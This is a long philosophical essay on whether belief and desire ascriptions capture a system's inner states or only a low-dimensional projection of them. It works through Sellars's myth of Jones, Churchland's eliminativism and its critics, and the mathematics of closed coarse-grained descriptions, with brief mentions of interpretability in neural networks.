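# Do belief and desire ascriptions describe a system's internal states or only a projection of them?

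## What does a belief ascription say about the inside of a system?

A belief ascription is a statement that a system believes something, such as that Ann believes it is raining, that a dog believes its owner is at the door, or that a chess program believes its queen is in danger. People make such statements mostly to explain or predict what someone does, and they do so without having looked inside anyone's head. Philosophers disagree about what makes these statements true. Some hold that a belief ascription describes a state inside the system, much as "the battery is flat" describes a state inside a car. Others hold that it gives at best a crude summary of a far more complicated inner condition, and that nothing inside the system need correspond to the phrase "the belief that it is raining". The dispute also matters to psychologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, people who study artificial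 neural networks.

### Ann and the umbrella

Ann is about to leave the house. She believes that it is raining and that an umbrella keeps rain off, and she wants to stay dry. Anyone who knows this will expect her to take an umbrella.

Ann's beliefs and her desire are propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire or hope that are directed at something a that-clause can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses a proposition. The content of a state is what it represents, and this determines what would make the state true, accurate or satisfied. Ann's belief that it is raining is true if it is raining, and her desire is satisfied if she stays dry. An ascription is the observer's sentence saying that she has one of these attitudes. The dispute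 is about how that sentence is related to the attitude, which is a state of Ann, if she has one.

The prediction depends on the attitude as well as the content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of an AI system that represents an earthquake, where it matters a good deal whether the system believes that the earthquake has happened or has the earthquake as a goal. The prediction also depends on the subject's other attitudes. Someone who is just as sure as Ann that it is raining, but who likes getting wet, will leave the umbrella at home. Such cases are a standard objection to defining each belief by the behaviour that goes with it, as philosophers once hoped to do, because the belief about the rain predicts behaviour only in combination with other attitudes.

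Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active, from dispositional ones, which a person can hold while they are inactive, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France during sleep. In a neural network, Chalmers suggests, the activity of the units would encode occurrent attitudes, and the connection weights would encode dispositional ones. He also distinguishes belief from its numerical counterpart, credence, or degree of belief. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 in rain.

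Not every successful prediction of this kind rests on an ascription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes John, who predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He may reason that she wants to be safe and believes stopping is safest, or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that the second explanation is right, and that philosophers and psychologists have exaggerated how much people reason about beliefs. John's success does not show that he thought about Betty's beliefs, and it shows even less about what was happening inside her.

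### Beliefs as unobserved causes

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. Many philosophers think this practice rests on a theory that posits beliefs and desires as unobserved causes of behaviour. The idea comes largely from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who presented it in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) as an invented story about human prehistory.

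Sellars imagines a community whose members talk only about public things. They can describe behaviour and discuss what an utterance means and whether it is true, but they have no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that his neighbours act intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he supposes that they have inner episodes, rather like speech, which guide what they do and sometimes end in audible speech. On this theory, when a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the inner episode, together with his hunger, causes him to eat, not the sentence he spoke. Because Jones models the inner episodes on speech, he can say that they mean something or are about something, just as he does with utterances. He does not suppose that they involve a hidden tongue moving or any sound. Physicists proceed in much the same way when they explain the behaviour of a gas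 by molecules they do not observe.

Introspection comes last in the story, when Jones teaches his neighbours to use the theory on themselves. When a man says "I am thinking that p", Jones applauds if the man's behaviour supports the claim and frowns if it does not. Through this training, the man learns to give fairly reliable reports without first watching his own behaviour.

Sellars's story does not have to be true as history. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* reconstructs his reasoning and shows that he needs only one coherent alternative to the view, which goes back to Descartes, that people can get concepts of mental states only from direct acquaintance with their own. Ausonio Marras objected that the story is not coherent. Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett found it too implausible to take seriously, because it describes people who can discuss the meanings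 of their utterances but have no notion of a thought. That objection is fair against the story as prehistory, but it is weaker against the claim that ascriptions now work as hypotheses about hidden causes, which could be true however people came by them. Sellars himself thought it misleading to say without qualification that concepts of thinking are theoretical, since people also use them to make reports.

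Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, makes the stronger claim that folk psychology is an empirical theory with rough laws. One such law is that if someone desires that p, believes that q would bring about p, and is able to bring about q, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, he brings about q. Ann's umbrella is an instance. On this view, a belief ascription is an explanatory hypothesis, which deserves credence to the extent that it does better than its rivals. But even familiar theories that work tolerably well can be false, and the things they posit may not exist. If ascriptions are hypotheses about inner causes, then findings about the inside of the system could refute them.

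### State spaces and projections

A system's state space is the set of all its possible states, with one dimension for each quantity needed to specify a state. For example, if three whole numbers, each from 0 to 9, fully describe a device at any moment, one possible state is (2, 7, 1). If we treat the numbers as coordinates, like length, breadth and height, each state is a point in a cube of 1,000 points. The state of a group of 500 units in a neural network is a list of 500 activity levels, so its state space has 500 dimensions. Nobody can picture a space with 500 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as for three.

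Now suppose the device has a display that shows only the first number. It shows 2 in both state (2, 7, 1) and state (2, 0, 9). The display performs a projection, which maps a state space to a space with fewer dimensions and gives many different states the same image. A shadow on a wall is a projection of a solid object in the same sense. Someone who reads a 2 off the display can rule out 900 of the 1,000 states but cannot tell which of the other 100 the device is in.

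A projection can also combine the original numbers. If the display showed the sum of the first two, it would read 9 for both (2, 7, 1) and (4, 5, 8). This projection is along a different direction through the cube.

Assent to a sentence loses more information than the display does. Suppose the device answers "yes" to some sentence whenever its first number is 2 or higher, and "no" otherwise. It answers "yes" for (2, 7, 1), (2, 0, 9) and (9, 4, 4), though the display would distinguish the third state from the first two. A "yes" leaves 800 states open. If all the states are equally likely, a full specification of the state carries about 10 bits, the first number about 3.3 bits, and the yes-or-no answer about 0.7 bits on average. The threshold also creates a sharp boundary where the states themselves have none. For example, (1, 7, 1) and (2, 7, 1) are neighbours in the cube but get opposite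 answers. People's assent looks similar in at least one respect, since two people with credences of 0.95 and 0.99 that it is raining will most likely both say yes when asked whether it is.

Whether a brain resembles this device in any relevant way is an empirical question. Churchland used "projection" in the state-space sense when he imagined a future neuroscience that would treat a sentence a speaker confidently accepts as a "one-dimensional projection" of a richer inner state.

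"Projection" also has an older, more familiar sense, in which an observer reads his own mind into another system. Someone who feels cold, for example, may assume that a baby is cold too and put a coat on it. Projection in this sense appears in simulation theory, a rival to the view that people ascribe attitudes by using a theory. Simulation theorists such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman hold that people do it by temporarily taking up the other's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* allows for a minimal version, simple projection, in which the observer makes no adjustments in imagination.

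A well-known experiment shows what can go wrong without such adjustments. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Joseph Perner showed children a puppet, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When asked where Maxi will look for it, children up to about four typically say the refrigerator, and children over five typically say the cupboard. An observer who assumed that Maxi knew whatever the observer knew would make the younger children's mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the usual interpretation is that children below four lack the concept of belief or grasp it poorly, and in particular do not appreciate that a belief can misrepresent the world. Some researchers think instead that the children have the concept but fail to use it in the task.

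The two senses of "projection" are independent. Churchland describes a Martian who ascribes beliefs to humans by applying the laws of folk psychology to their behaviour, although his own psychology is nothing like theirs. He does not read his own mind into them, but each of his ascriptions could still lump together a vast number of different brain states, which would make it a projection in the state-space sense. Philosophers who ask whether ascriptions capture inner states or only a projection of them are using the word in that sense.

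### Information, cause and prediction

"Only a projection" sounds like a single complaint, but there are at least three questions in it.

An ascription carries information about a system's inner state if its truth rules out some of the states the system might otherwise have been in. This condition is easy to meet. Churchland recalls that people once literally believed that the wind could be angry and the sea furious. They were wrong about the sea, but a sailor who heard that it was furious still learned something true about the height of the waves. So showing that belief ascriptions are informative is not enough to defend them.

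*Does it pick out a distinct part that causes behaviour?* Suppose the display shows the sum of all three numbers, and the device has a motor whose speed depends on the third number alone. The display reads 10 in state (2, 7, 1) and 11 in state (5, 5, 1), but the motor runs at the same speed in both. The reading of 10 is informative, but no component of the device has that value. If the display showed the third number instead, it would pick out what drives the motor. Jones's theory requires ascriptions that pick out causes in this way, since his inner episodes are supposed to make people act.

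*Do ascriptions together suffice to predict what the system will do next?* In the earlier example, the display shows only the first number. If the second number moves into first place at each step, two devices in states (2, 7, 1) and (2, 0, 9) both show 2 now, but one will show 7 next and the other 0, so the present reading is not enough to predict the next. If instead the first number went up by one at each step, both would show 3 next, and an observer could ignore the other two numbers. A reduced description is closed if, as in this second case, its present value is enough to fix its next value. In the human case, the laws that Churchland lists contain escape clauses such as "barring confusion, distraction, etc.", because something other than the ascribed attitudes can upset the prediction. These clauses do not settle the matter against folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy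 notes, following Nancy Cartwright, that respectable claims in the physical sciences also often hold only when all else is equal. The answer depends on how often the exceptions arise, and whether one can explain them by citing more beliefs and desires or has to go outside that vocabulary.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Ann's belief about the rain might be a separate item in her brain that makes her reach for her umbrella, even though the full list of her beliefs and desires leaves much of her day unpredictable. Conversely, an opponent might predict a chess program's moves well by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, even though no single part of the program is that desire.

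The main philosophical positions answer these questions differently. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, playing the right causal role. For them, a true ascription gives information about the inner state and identifies a cause in it, whether or not ascriptions suffice for prediction. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief, so an ascription describes what the inner state makes the system apt to do, other things being equal, without identifying any part of that state. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour, so the test of an ascription is substantial, if not perfect, success in prediction, and no inner part has to match it. Eliminativists deny that beliefs and desires, as folk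 psychology conceives them, exist, so they answer no to the questions about cause and prediction, though they can grant that ascriptions carry some information.

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, judges that representationalism is probably the dominant view. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. To believe this is, among other things, to be disposed to go to the fridge if one wants a beer and to feel surprised if there is none.

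The difference is clearest when a system's internal states are unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical alien, Rudolfo, who arrives in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His behaviour is perfectly normal by human standards. An interpretationist can say, based on what Rudolfo does and would do, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A dispositionalist can say much the same, though one like Schwitzgebel will also care about what Rudolfo is disposed to feel. A representationalist may well guess that Rudolfo has the belief, but this is a guess about what is in his head, and examining the inside of his head could prove it wrong.

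## Why did Churchland think that sentences are projections of a richer state?

In 1981 Churchland offered the idea that a sentence is a projection of a richer inner state as one of three imagined futures for neuroscience. He had no measurements to support it, and asked his readers to indulge "the lack of actual substance". The idea is more than speculation because he had first argued that folk psychology is an empirical theory with a very poor record.

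Churchland defends eliminative materialism. He expects a completed neuroscience to displace folk psychology instead of absorbing it, and he expects scientists to reject the existence of beliefs and desires, as they have with other things that false theories posited. He argues that folk psychology leaves most mental phenomena unexplained, has made no progress for twenty-five centuries, and does not connect with the sciences around it. He grants that these objections do not prove the theory false, but he thinks that people should take its elimination seriously as a possibility.

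### Is there a theory to eliminate?

All three charges presuppose that folk psychology is a theory, since a skill can't be faulted for stagnating or for fitting badly with other sciences. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, define the "theory-theory" as the view that people predict and explain one another by drawing on a stored body of information, or misinformation, about psychological processes. Simulation theorists think that people mostly use their own minds as a model instead. If they are right, people may have no stored theory of the mind for neuroscience to refute.

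Churchland was writing before the main simulation theorists, but his Martian, who ascribes attitudes to humans by applying laws, suggests a reply to them. The Martian and a human simulator could both conclude that Ann believes it is raining. They would be making the same claim about Ann, and if she has no such state, they are both wrong. The reply needs a distinction that Stich and Ravenscroft draw in *What is folk psychology?* between two senses of "folk psychology". The term can mean a theory that people have in their heads and use to predict behaviour, or the theory of mind implicit in everyday talk about mental states. Simulation theory threatens only the first of these. An eliminativist can give that up and still hold that everyday talk commits people to states that do not exist.

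### What folk psychology fails to explain

Churchland lists many phenomena that he says folk psychology leaves unexplained, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the function of sleep, perceptual illusions and the speed with which memory finds what is relevant. Another is the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. Saying that the thrower wanted to hit the car and believed it was in range does not explain how the arm makes an accurate throw. He concludes that folk psychology is at best a superficial account of something deeper.

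Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that nobody can know in advance which phenomena a single theory should explain. Optics advanced more slowly because people expected it to explain facts about the physiology and psychology of vision. Critics of Lavoisier's chemistry complained that it explained how metals form compounds but not why they shine. Similarly, a theory of why people act as they do may not need to explain sleep. Horgan and Woodward add that cognitive psychologists have used concepts descended from folk psychology to build detailed theories of vision, memory and learning.

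This works well enough for sleep and snowballs, but less well for learning, which Churchland singles out. On the folk account, learning means acquiring and storing attitudes such as beliefs. But an infant first has to learn how to form, combine and store them, and it cannot learn that by storing beliefs. It is surely fair to expect a theory of belief to explain how people come to have beliefs at all. One possible response is to deny that infants have to learn this. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher and perhaps the best-known defender of beliefs as real inner causes, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking has a sentence-like form from birth. Churchland mentions this response but rejects it.

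In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor points out that folk psychology predicts behavior well, and better than we can predict the weather. Suppose a stranger telephones from Arizona and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. He accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. From this, the stranger can predict where Fodor's body will be several days later, after a journey across the country, and meet him at the airport. No one could make this prediction from physics or neuroscience.

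Churchland calls the success of everyday prediction remarkable, but he suspects that it owes more to "selective application and forced interpretation" than to insight. That fairly describes many explanations people give after the event, when they can find a reason for almost anything. It fits the airport case badly, because the stranger names a time and a place in advance. A better reply would be that such successes do not count against eliminativism, because the stranger could make the same prediction from the rule that people who say they will be on a flight usually are. That rule could hold because sentences carry information about some richer state that nobody has yet described, which is what Churchland goes on to imagine.

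### Twenty-five centuries without progress

Churchland says that over the past two or three thousand years, people have stopped explaining the wind and the sea by their moods and now apply folk psychology only to humans and the higher animals. Even there, he thinks we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. He calls folk psychology a degenerating research programme, a term he borrows from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who judged theories by whether they keep predicting new facts.

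Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has gone unchanged. They conjecture that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained conduct more by fixed character traits, and that people today more readily appeal to circumstances and unconscious motives. They also point out that psychologists have used belief-like and desire-like states to make surprising predictions that experiments then confirmed. Even if folk psychology has not changed, that would be an odd reason to dismiss these psychologists' theories. Ordinary notions of pushing and pulling have not changed either, and nobody rejects the physics of forces for that reason.

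Their best reply is that most people use folk psychology to explain particular events, such as why Ann took her umbrella, rather than to discover laws. Detectives and historians also look for the causes of particular events. The everyday knowledge that a rock will shatter a pot, or that a camel without water will die, has hardly changed in a thousand years, and this is no reason to doubt it. If people ascribe attitudes by simulation, the lack of progress is even less surprising, because they are exercising an ability rather than developing a theory.

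Unlike folk psychology, though, the old generalisation that camels die without water has outside support, because physiologists can now explain why it is true. If neuroscientists could support folk psychology in the same way, its lack of progress would hardly matter.

### Isolation from the other sciences

Particle physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience already fit together into one account of what human beings are and how their bodies work. Belief and desire have no place in that account, and Churchland sees little prospect that they will gain one through reduction. McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, explains what Churchland means by reduction. A new theory reduces an old one if it contains a good enough image of the old theory's main principles to serve the same purposes. How good the image is can vary. Relativity theory contains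 a close image of Newton's mechanics, so physicists could keep Newton's laws as an approximation. Modern chemistry contains nothing much like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, so they dropped it. Churchland expects the fate of folk psychology to be more like that of phlogiston theory than that of Newton's mechanics.

Horgan and Woodward agree that a reduction is unlikely, but deny that we can infer from this whether beliefs exist. They appeal to the philosopher Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, which holds that every particular mental event is identical with a particular brain event, but that no laws link kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Ann's belief this morning that it is raining would be one neural event, and her neighbour's belief that it is raining would be another, perhaps quite unlike it. Each could cause someone to pick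 up an umbrella, even if no neuroscientist could say what the two had in common. So folk psychology could be true even if reduction fails. But Davidson's view gives no positive reason to think that beliefs exist.

In *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, McCauley accepts that some theories are too unlike for either to contain an image of the other, but he denies that one of them must therefore be eliminated. Phlogiston, caloric fluid (once the supposed substance of heat) and the medieval theory of impetus were all replaced by later theories within the same science. Psychology and neuroscience, by contrast, study people at the same time but at different levels of organisation. McCauley finds no case in the past century or so in which a lower-level theory eliminated an established science at a higher level. Following the philosopher William Wimsatt, he argues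 that a bad fit makes the higher-level theory harder to do without, because no lower-level theory can explain what it explains.

This supports folk psychology less than it may seem to. The sciences that survived had journals, university departments and research techniques. Everyday talk of beliefs has none of these, although social psychologists use it. McCauley also allows that a notion can disappear gradually within one science, as "natural motions" did between Aristotle and Newton. In 1986 he thought it "not unreasonable" to expect the eventual elimination of common-sense psychology.

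Churchland could reply, as he wrote in 1981, that the theory that replaces folk psychology need not be about neurons. It could be a better account of the abstract organisation of cognition, and would then compete with folk psychology at the same level, as modern chemistry competed with the theory of phlogiston. But he had no such theory to offer, and folk psychology's poor fit with neuroscience does not show that one exists. McCauley says that Churchland and his wife and collaborator, the philosopher Patricia Churchland, later softened their eliminativism and moved towards a view on which psychology and neuroscience correct each other.

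### The alchemist's defence

Functionalists thought their view made the failure of reduction harmless. They hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning how perception produces it and how it combines with other states to produce behaviour. Brains, computers and Martians could all have states with this role, so a theory of neurons could never replace the description of them as beliefs. Churchland responds with a story about alchemy.

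Churchland argues that the functionalist's defence of folk psychology would protect it however bad a theory it was. His example is a version of alchemy in which four spirits, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, gave substances their properties. Mercury, for example, made metals shiny and able to melt. Atomic chemists sorted substances into categories that did not match this scheme, and the spirits were abandoned. Churchland imagines a last defender who claims that "ensouled by mercury" describes a functional state. Anything is in that state if it tends to reflect light, to liquefy when heated and to unite with other matter in the same state. The defender concludes that atomic chemistry is no threat to alchemy, since many different arrangements of atoms could meet this definition. He can even claim that alchemists knew how to make gold, in the weak sense that they could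 make things with many of gold's familiar properties. One could defend phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine in the same way.

Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, think that the functional character of folk psychology counts in its favour. They agree that the theory could be radically mistaken about something, such as the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires because it does not satisfy the theory. But if the theory is only about the causal roles of states, and not what those states are made of, then the evidence that people satisfy it is unusually strong.

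Alchemy does not obviously have that kind of evidence behind it. A functional definition cannot save a theory if the laws in the definition are false, and the alchemists' gold was never as good as mined gold. Their defender has to weaken the meaning of "gold" until it covers what they made. Folk psychology would need the same defence only if its laws failed as badly, and people who want to stay dry and believe that it is raining usually take their umbrellas. Still, when Ann takes hers, we learn only that something in her had the right effect on that occasion, whereas a belief is supposed to also guide what she infers, what she says and what surprises her. The alchemy story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that irreducibility is a defence in itself, but whether folk psychology is as bad as alchemy depends on how well its laws have held up.

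### Could any evidence count against beliefs?

Some critics think that the record is irrelevant. Churchland attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that folk psychology describes an ideal of rationality, so people's failures to live up to it do not refute it. Churchland replies that the rationality in the folk laws is modest, and that we do not value everything these laws describe. For example, one of them predicts that someone who wants with all his heart for something to be true, and learns that it is not, will be shattered unless he has unusual strength of character.

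A more famous objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. To make a meaningful statement, the objector says, one must have a belief to express and an intention to communicate it. If eliminativism is true, nobody has beliefs or intentions, so the eliminativist's own statement is meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland replies that the objection assumes that meaningful speech requires beliefs and intentions, and that one could just as well conclude that this theory of meaning is wrong. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, a defender of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made things alive, could have argued that if a man who denied its existence was right, he had no vital spirit, so he was dead and his words were meaningless.

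The parallel shows that the objection begs the question, but also how much eliminativists still have to explain. Biologists can now explain what makes things alive without appealing to vital spirit, but in 1981 Churchland had no comparable account of what makes a statement meaningful without appealing to belief. Van der Burg and Eardley raise a practical version of this problem, arguing that neuroscience can displace folk psychology only if people have some way to use the content of neuroscience. Churchland suggests that people might learn the new vocabulary, apply it to themselves and stop talking about beliefs "even in the marketplace". He adds that they might carry on talking as before, because old habits are hard to break.

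### Shadows on the wall

The idea that sentences are projections comes from the first of three futures that Churchland imagined. That future concerns what ordinary sentences might turn out to be, and it would require no change in how people talk. In the second, people adopt an artificial language whose strings, "übersatzen", are neither true nor false, and "übersatzenal attitudes" replace beliefs and desires. In the third, implanted devices connect people's brains directly, and libraries fill with recordings of neural activity instead of books.

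Suppose that neuroscientists discover laws that hold for all terrestrial brains. These laws treat a brain at any moment as a configuration of "solids" in a phase space (a state space) with four or five dimensions. Each solid fills a region of that space, as a brick fills a region of ordinary three-dimensional space. The laws describe how the solids move, change and interact, and how they are related to the senses and the muscles. As in astronomy, nobody can take account of everything, but the usual approximations give excellent predictions, at least in the short term. The theory also explains learning, mental illness and differences in intelligence, which Churchland lists among folk psychology's failures.

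Churchland does not explain why he chose four or five dimensions, which is few for a brain with billions of neurons. In later work he used spaces with one dimension for each neuron in a population.

In the imagined theory, a declarative sentence that Ann would confidently accept, such as "It is raining", is a one-dimensional projection of one of the solids in her brain. Churchland describes Wernicke's and Broca's areas as a "compound lens" that projects the solid onto the speaker's own language. Neurologists traditionally associate Wernicke's area with understanding language and Broca's area with producing it. Churchland compares the resulting projections to the shadows in Plato's cave, where prisoners who have only ever seen shadows take them for the real things.

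Because a projection depends on the shape of the object projected, Churchland grants that sentences carry "significant information" about the solids, which is why people can communicate with them. But a projection has fewer dimensions than its object, so sentences reflect only a narrow part of the inner state. He writes that a system of propositional attitudes such as folk psychology must therefore fail to capture what is going on, although it may reflect enough of the surface to sustain an alchemy-like tradition. He concludes that, according to the new theory, there are no law-governed states of the kind that folk psychology posits.

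One might resist that conclusion even within the story. Since each sentence is a projection of a particular solid, the solid behind "It is raining" could be Ann's belief that it is raining, which people had so far described only crudely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports that early eliminativists sometimes held that there are no mental states, only brain states, and sometimes that mental states exist but turn out to be brain states. On the second, milder version, "belief" might be like "germ", a loose word for something real that scientists now describe more precisely. Churchland chooses the harsher version because, in his story, the real laws hold for the solids in all their dimensions, and the folk description leaves out most of those dimensions.

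### The argument in steps

Churchland does not present the projection passage as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Every declarative sentence that a speaker would confidently accept is a low-dimensional projection of an inner state.
2. Such a projection leaves out much of the inner state.
3. Propositional attitudes are no more detailed than these sentences, so they leave out as much.
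4. The omitted part makes so much difference to what happens next that no laws hold for the attitudes alone.
5. Folk psychology posits attitudes as states that obey laws.
6. So there are no states of the kind that folk psychology posits.

The claim that sentences are projections (1) is a supposition about what neuroscientists might find, but elsewhere in the paper Churchland gives reasons to expect something similar. Each brain has to learn to use language, and it carries out other cognitive activity before it does. Language also evolved late and is one skill among many. He therefore finds it odd to model all cognitive activity on the elements of language. These reasons make it plausible that sentences are the products of a more basic process, but they do not show that the process involves solids or has only a few dimensions.

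Churchland's third scenario, which is meant to show how much two connected brains might exchange, provides figures for the claim that sentences leave a great deal out (2). The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, contains about 200 million fibres. If each fibre can be in one of two states each second, the callosum can carry at least 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits a second. Churchland puts the capacity of spoken English at under 500 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk without a break for more than four and a half days to pass on what the callosum could carry in one second.

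Speech is much too slow to convey everything that the two hemispheres could exchange. But these figures are capacities, and if many fibres tend to fire together, the callosum carries less information than it could. Churchland also mentions people born without a callosum, who show little or no deficit in behaviour, apparently because their hemispheres have learned to use less direct pathways. If those pathways have a lower capacity, as seems likely, the hemispheres can manage with much less information than a callosum could carry. We also can't tell from the number of bits which of them matter. A video of a chess game may take up millions of bits a second, but a written record of the moves, which takes up very few, is enough to work out which moves are legal next.

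The step from sentences to attitudes (3) is harder to make for desire than for belief. If Ann accepts the sentence "It is raining", she probably believes it. But she can want to stay dry without accepting "I will stay dry", because she may doubt that she will. She would accept "I want to stay dry", but this sentence expresses a belief about her desire, and people can be wrong about what they want. One could extend the idea to wishes and requests, so that "Keep me dry!" is the projection of a desire. The projection would then have to preserve both the content and the difference between believing and wanting, since predictions of what Ann will do depend on both.

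Alternatively, the projection could be the observer's ascription, "Ann wants to stay dry". This would also cover dogs and infants, to whom people ascribe beliefs although they have no sentences to accept. But it changes Churchland's account, because the image would reach the observer through Ann's behaviour instead of her language areas. Churchland does not discuss these difficulties. He may be able to extend the idea to desire, but the passage covers only belief, and folk psychology needs both to explain why Ann takes her umbrella.

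The argument depends mostly on the claim that no laws hold for the attitudes alone (4). The device's display shows only one of its three numbers, but that number may still be enough to predict the next one displayed, depending on how the three numbers change. So a defender of folk psychology can accept that sentences are projections, and that both sentences and attitudes omit most of the inner state, and still hold that beliefs and desires obey laws of their own.

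Churchland passes over this possibility rather quickly. He writes that sentences cannot represent the deeper reality in *all* the respects that matter, which is hard to deny if they are projections of the kind he describes. He then concludes that folk psychology must fail to capture what is going on, but a description can miss some of what matters and still be right about the rest.

In the imagined future, the attitudes have no laws of their own because Churchland has stipulated that the real laws hold for the solids. In the actual world, he has to rely on the three charges. But folk psychology could leave gaps in what it explains even if attitudes obeyed laws, as long as those laws were rough and held only within a limited range. It could also progress slowly in that case if most people only want to use it. Its isolation from neuroscience could become better evidence, because if attitudes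 do obey laws, neuroscientists should eventually be able to explain why, at least roughly. A long failure to do so would support Churchland, but in 1981 neuroscience was too young for its failure to be strong evidence.

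## Can a description that omits most of a state capture something real?

A description of a system in terms of beliefs and desires could omit most of its internal state and still follow laws of its own. There is an exact mathematical condition for when a reduced description does this.

### When a summary can predict itself

Let s be the full state of a system, and let F be the rule that takes each state to the next one. Let p be a projection, so that p(s) is what an observer reads off when the system is in state s. The description is closed if there is a rule G such that

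p(F(s)) = G(p(s)) for every state s.

On the left, the system takes a step and then the observer reads the display. On the right, the observer reads the display before the system steps and works out the next reading from that reading alone. If the two routes always agree, the observer never needs the rest of the state to predict the display. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the same condition for coarse-graining, the physicists' term for grouping many detailed states under one summary.

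Take a system with two quantities, x and y, whose values at the next step are

x' = 0.9x
y' = 0.3x + 0.5y.

An observer who records only x has a closed description, because the next x is always nine tenths of the present one, whatever y is. Recording only y does not give a closed description, because the present y does not determine the next one. The states (0, 1) and (1, 1) both have y = 1, but y goes to 0.5 from the first and to 0.8 from the second.

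One might conclude that y is hopelessly entangled with x, and that any single number involving y will have the same trouble. But the combination 3x − 4y is closed:

3x' − 4y' = 3(0.9x) − 4(0.3x + 0.5y) = 1.5x − 2y = 0.5(3x − 4y).

It halves at every step. In the state (0, 1) it is −4 and goes to −2, and in (1, 1) it is −1 and goes to −0.5.

All three descriptions reduce two dimensions to one, but only two of them have laws of their own. Whether a description has its own laws therefore depends on which quantity the observer keeps. If "It is raining" is a one-dimensional projection of something in Ann's brain, it could be like x or like y, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it is a projection.

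The example gives Churchland some support. The only closed weighted sums of x and y are multiples of x and of 3x − 4y, so an observer who chose the weights at random would almost certainly get a sum that isn't closed. But people did not choose their psychological vocabulary at random. They have been predicting one another for thousands of years and had reason to keep the words that helped. This makes it more likely that "believes" tracks something with predictive value, though not that it tracks something closed.

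An observer who can measure only y can also predict it better by remembering past readings. The next reading is always 1.4 times the present one minus 0.45 times the one before, so after readings of 1 and then 0.8, the next is 0.67. The earlier reading makes up for the missing x. People who predict what Ann will do also draw on what she has done before.

### Gases and networks

A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. An engineer uses pressure, volume and temperature instead. For a fixed amount of gas, any two of these numbers approximately determine the third. If someone slowly pushes a piston into an insulated cylinder, the engineer can calculate the new pressure and temperature from the old ones and the change in volume. A vast number of molecular arrangements share the same three values, and the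 engineer does not need to know which one the gas is in.

The gas does not strictly meet the condition, which has to hold for *every* state. In a few of the possible arrangements, the molecules are about to rush into one corner of the cylinder, so the gas has its usual pressure now but will have an extraordinary one shortly afterwards. These arrangements are so rare that nobody expects to see one. A more practical exception is a gas that has just burst through a valve, which has no single pressure or temperature until it settles down. The description is therefore only nearly closed, and only under suitable conditions, and it would be unfair to hold descriptions in terms of belief to a stricter standard.

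A simplified gas meets the condition exactly, provided that the rule G may give probabilities instead of a definite next value. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) discuss such a gas, the Ehrenfest model, in *Software in the natural world*. Its molecules sit in two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion possible states, but the number of molecules on the left is enough to give the odds for the next number. If the chosen molecule always moves and 30 of the 40 are on the left, the number will fall to 29 with probability 3/4 and rise to 31 with probability 1/4, whichever 30 molecules they are.

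Mathematicians call this property strong lumpability. A grouping is strongly lumpable if all the detailed states that share a summary value have the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's theorem that a grouping is strongly lumpable if and only if, however the system starts, the summary's present value gives all the available information about its future. When a grouping falls short, one can measure how nearly closed the summary is. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) finds the rule for the summary that best fits the full dynamics and calculates the size of the remaining discrepancy.

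Rosas and colleagues use a slightly looser notion, informational closure. A summary is informationally closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the whole history of the full state does. By this standard even y passes, since its past readings reveal x. They also define causal closure, which requires that every difference in the full state that matters to the summary's future shows up in the summary, and they prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. They take software as their model. When a program sets c to a + b, the value of c depends on a and b and not on what individual electrons are doing. They caution that if the researcher cannot observe the full state, the result is only a best guess about causes.

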